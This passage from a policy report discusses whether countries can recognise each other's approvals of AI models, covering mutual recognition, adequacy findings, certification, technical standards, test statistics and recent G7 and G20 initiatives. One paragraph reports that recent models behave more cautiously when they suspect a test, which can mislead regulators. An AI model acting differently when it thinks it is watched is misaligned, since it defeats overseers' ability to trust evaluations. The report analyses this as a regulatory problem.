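Under a mutual recognition agreement for ordinary goods, each country usually keeps its own rules and trusts the other's laboratories to test products against them. The EU's AI Act similarly allows testing bodies outside the EU to assess high-risk systems if their country has an agreement with the EU, but they have to apply the EU's requirements.

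Chan went further in *G7 France*, a publication for the June 2026 summit in Évian. With Chris Alden and Corneliu Bjola, Chan proposed that G7 members accept each other's safety assessments of high-risk AI agents (systems that carry out tasks by themselves). Their particular priorities include autonomous cyber defence and military decision support. These seem hard places to start, because governments share little about their defences even with allies.

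The World Internet Conference's *Frontier AI Safety and Governance* (2026) suggests a slower route, in which countries first compare testing methods and evaluate models jointly, and only then "gradually explore" recognising each other's results. Its contributors come mostly from Chinese companies and institutions, though one of the three leaders was a Cambridge researcher.

Under an adequacy-style finding, country B would examine country A's AI laws and regulators as a whole, and then admit every system that A approved. This idea appears to have no prominent sponsor, perhaps because a test of essential equivalence would have little to compare in several countries. *An Evaluation Framework for National AI Regulation* (Prabhakar, R S and colleagues, 2026) compared official policy in seven countries and the EU. Japan's AI law relies on guidance and public disclosure rather than penalties for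 companies, and the United States has no comprehensive federal statute. Prabhakar and colleagues warn against treating binding and voluntary instruments as interchangeable, because guidance can be more detailed than a law and still carry no penalty.

Certification would avoid that problem by examining companies. *Aiming for AI Interoperability* (Faveri, Shank et al., 2025) describes companies that do not know which AI frameworks to follow or whom to hire to check their compliance. It proposes certification as the "unifying layer" between national systems. Google's charitable arm funded the work, and a company like Google would save money if one certificate counted everywhere. CBPR attracted few companies partly because its certificate rarely replaced a national requirement, and an AI certificate could fail for the same reason.

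What the certificate covers also matters. In a 2026 paper also titled *Position*, Wasi, Islam and colleagues point out that ISO 27001, a widely used security standard, certifies how a company manages information. A developer can have good procedures and still release a model that gives dangerous advice, so an AI certificate would have to cover how the product behaves. Even then, a model can respond unexpectedly to a request that nobody tried during certification.

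Wasi and colleagues propose a shared technical format instead. Each AI system would come with a machine-readable file that reports its bias, energy use and data sources in a standard way. National laws would still determine what is acceptable. They hope the file will spread through government purchasing, as lists of software components did in the United States. It could spare companies much duplicated paperwork, but its three main subjects leave out most of what a behaviour specification covers, including how a system responds to dangerous requests and political questions.

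AI companies want standards for testing too. Semafor's *AI CEOs pitch G7 leaders on global standards forum for advanced models* (2026) reports that at the Évian summit, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, suggested an international forum, possibly led by the United States, to set standards for advanced models. The session produced no binding commitments, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic and Google DeepMind called for a US-led AI coalition*.

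| Tool | What country B would accept | What exists in late 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Mutual recognition | Another country's testers or test results | A legal basis in the EU's AI Act, and proposals by Chan and the World Internet Conference |
| Adequacy-style finding | Another country's laws and regulators | An idea borrowed from privacy law |
| Certification | A company's procedures, or possibly a product | Certificates for information security and data handling, and a proposal by Faveri and colleagues |
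| Technical standards | A common way of testing and reporting | Early European standards, and proposals by Wasi and colleagues and AI companies |

### A model from country A seeks entry to country B

Suppose country A's regulator has approved a chatbot after testing it with 3,000 dangerous requests, such as for help making a biological weapon. The developer wants to offer the chatbot in country B. Both countries forbid such help. But B also forbids chatbots to recommend a candidate during an election campaign, while A lets them do so if the user asks.

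| Part of A's approval | Can B rely on it? |
|---|---|
| Inspection of the developer's security and incident reporting | Yes, if B trusts A's inspectors |
| Tests of dangerous requests in A's language | Mostly, for the same version with the same safeguards |
| Tests of dangerous requests in B's language | Only if A carried them out |
| Tests of political answers | No, because A tested against a different rule |

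How the developer complies with B's election rule can affect whether A's weapons test results still hold, even though the two seem unrelated. If the developer adds a filter that blocks recommendations of candidates, the results should still hold, because a filter that only blocks answers cannot make the model give more dangerous ones. If the developer instead retrains the model to be neutral about elections, B will receive a different model from the one A tested, and the retraining might also have changed how it responds to dangerous requests. Somebody should then repeat the weapons tests.

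The two countries might also set different pass marks for the same rule. A may tolerate one dangerous answer in 1,000 requests and B only one in 10,000. B therefore needs A's figures and methods as well as the certificate. The World Internet Conference recommends that evaluators state the limits of their tests and distinguish what a model could do without safeguards from the risk that remains when safeguards are in place. That distinction would be particularly useful to B if the developer published the model's weights, because users could then run the model without its safeguards.

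So B could reuse much of the work on weapons but would have to run the political tests itself. That would still save time and money, especially if B has few specialists in biological weapons. Recognition would then work a little like Japan's extra rules for European data, where the countries share most requirements and one adds its own. But there the exporting side wanted extra protection for its data, whereas here the importing country wants extra limits on a product.

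### Testing a model instead of a legal system

An adequacy decision rests largely on laws and assurances, because the European Commission cannot observe most of what a foreign intelligence agency does with personal data. A regulator deciding whether to accept another country's approval of an AI system can check more directly, by sending the model the same requests the first regulator used and seeing whether the results are similar. If the first regulator was careless or favoured a local company, the second has a fair chance of finding out.

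However, even a chatbot with a perfect test result could fail many times in use. Suppose it gave no dangerous answers to the 3,000 requests. If its true failure rate is *p*, and each request is an independent trial, the chance of this result is (1 − *p*)³⁰⁰⁰. This falls to 5% when *p* is about 0.001, so the regulator can be reasonably confident only that the model fails less than once in 1,000 requests. If people in B made 200,000 such requests a year, the model could still give up to 200,000 × 0.001 = 200 dangerous answers. The calculation assumes that the test requests resemble the real ones. People who want a weapon will keep rewording their requests until one works, so the true number could be higher.

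Models also change much faster than legal systems. The Commission reviews an adequacy decision at least every four years, while a developer can change a system prompt in an afternoon. The World Internet Conference recommends a fresh review after each major version update, but a developer may call an update minor even if it affects the answers that B cares about. Several experts at a meeting described by Tanner and colleagues wanted continuous assessment instead, partly because models drift.

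Recent models often treat a situation as a possible test. If a model behaves more cautiously when it does so, A and B can run the same tests, get the same reassuring results and both be wrong about how the model behaves in real use. Repeating a test protects B against a dishonest regulator but not against this error. Evidence from real use would help, but the developer holds most of it, and privacy law may limit what the developer can send abroad.

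The directors of Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, told the prime minister in a letter of 29 November 2026 that nobody knows how to ensure that a model consistently acts as its developers intend (quoted in Faisal, 2026, *UK Warns AI Is Outpacing Human Oversight*). A government that approves a model is therefore judging the evidence available at the time.

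The World Internet Conference proposes checks at three levels: the developer's commitments and records, the model's behaviour, and the technical system that runs it. For the third, it recommends exploring hardware attestation, in which a chip provides signed evidence of the software it is running. B could then confirm that its residents are using the version that A tested.

Direct testing makes B less dependent on A's word, but B still has to trust A's institutions. Someone in A must watch for updates, report incidents promptly and withdraw an approval if necessary, even when the developer is a large local employer. The American privacy cases depended on similar questions about independence and effective supervision. Many countries also have little testing capacity. The World Internet Conference assessed 24 countries and found that fewer than 40% had relatively stable arrangements for adversarial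 testing and safety audits.

### What governments had agreed by late 2026

The most developed arrangement among the large democracies is the Hiroshima AI Process, which the G7 began in 2023. It produced a voluntary code of conduct with 11 actions for organisations that develop advanced AI. According to the OECD's *Hiroshima AI Reporting Framework*, organisations answer structured questions on topics such as risk assessment and incident reporting. Organisations submitted 25 reports in the first round. The OECD (2026) launched a simpler version of the framework in May and listed more than 50 organisations that had promised to report. The list included OpenAI and Microsoft, but not Anthropic or Google.

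These reports could help a foreign regulator understand a developer's procedures. But they are not approvals, and they describe how organisations manage risk rather than what a chatbot should answer. In a declaration on 29 May, the digital ministers of the G7 (2026) praised the framework and promised to "initiate discussions" on making AI risk assessments more comparable. Tanner and colleagues observe that the G7 leaders did not mention the Hiroshima process in their texts at Évian three weeks later.

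The leaders did agree on "impartial evaluations and common standards" for assessing models, as quoted in *The Sovereignty-Cooperation Paradox Shaping the Digital Future of the G7* (Bitter, 2026). Their most specific commitments on behaviour concerned children. They wanted AI systems to suit the user's age, for instance by adapting a chatbot's language for a child. They also wanted coordinated action against AI-generated images of child sexual abuse.

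Britain wants a broader agreement. Prime Minister Andy Burnham will use the country's 2027 G20 presidency to seek a "Manchester Compact" on AI. *We need to draw a line in the sand* (Prime Minister's Office, 2026) lists the compact's four proposed guardrails.

| Proposed guardrail | How specific is it about behaviour? |
|---|---|
| AI does what "we" want, and people can notice when it goes wrong and step in | Clear on human control, vague on whose wishes count |
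| Developers are open about risks and report incidents quickly | Concerns developers rather than models |
| Independent experts can check how developers manage risks | Concerns developers, but could support recognition of tests |
| AI serves science and medicine and stays out of the hands of bad actors | Names a goal, but no forbidden answers |

Almost any government could endorse this list, even those that disagree about elections or Taiwan. The word "we" does not specify whether the model should serve the user or the neighbour in the case of the old conviction. The guardrail on independent checks is more promising because countries cannot recognise each other's evaluations until somebody carries them out. AISI was due to publish details of proposed international standards before the G20 meeting in Miami in December 2026, and these may be more precise.

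Chatham House's *How the UK should push for safer AI* (2026) argues that the British plan needs the support of the United States and China. Getting both will be difficult. Stan's *The US will ask the G20 not to build anything to govern AI* (2026) reported in September that Washington would press members not to create new oversight bodies for AI. The G20 cannot compel anyone, but national governments often cite its agreed wording when they act at home. The American position does not rule out recognition, because two existing agencies could accept each other's results without a new institution. Britain has put international agreement ahead of a dedicated AI law, according to Business Quarter's *Britain prioritises international agreement on AI regulation* (2026).

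China has its own project, the World AI Cooperation Organization. Twenty-nine countries, none of them Western, signed the agreement to establish it in July 2026. Participants in the discussion reported by Tanner and colleagues doubted that it involved clear commitments. The United Nations brought all 193 member states together in Geneva that month, but the mandate for these meetings covers only one more, in May 2027. Governments could end up recognising approvals within two separate groups but not between them.

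### The weakest rule and the largest market

Recognition may reward the country with the weakest checks. Suppose ten countries accept one another's approvals, and each regulator has a 5% chance of wrongly passing a particular dangerous model. If their mistakes are independent and the developer can apply to all ten, there is about a 40% chance (1 − 0.95¹⁰) that at least one will pass the model, which would admit it to all ten countries. The danger is smaller if the regulators tend to make the same mistakes, but larger if some of them compete to attract developers.

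Governments can reduce this risk by recognising results only for rules they share, setting a common pass mark and making developers disclose earlier rejections. B can also keep the right to retest a model and suspend recognition, much as the European Commission can suspend an adequacy decision. Requiring each developer to apply in its home country would prevent it from shopping around for approval. But since most leading developers are American or Chinese, those two governments would then make most of the decisions.

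The other objection is that recognition favours the largest market. Arthur Mensch, head of the French developer Mistral, said after the Évian meeting that American companies could become unassailable abroad by "owning the standards and enforcing them", according to Politico's *West plays nice on AI in bid to shut out China* (2026). Mistral competes with those companies, so Mensch has an interest in the argument. But Wasi and colleagues, who favour common standards, also warn that established firms can capture them and burden small competitors with costs. They want open standards with free tools that any company can use. Brookings' *G7 should accept AI standards offer, but make it enforceable* (2026) supports the executives' proposal, provided that governments and civil society help write the standards and someone can enforce them.

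A country that refused to recognise another's approvals would still depend on large countries. Bitter recounts that on 12 June 2026 the US government ordered Anthropic to suspend two frontier models on national security grounds, and the company shut them down worldwide without notice. Users in other countries lost access even though their own governments had not ordered a suspension.

If a small country without a testing centre rejects foreign evaluations, it must usually rely on the developer's own account of the model or keep the model out. Burnham has offered other governments the expertise of AISI, which would let them get a second opinion without a treaty. They would still have to decide what a chatbot may tell their voters about a candidate.
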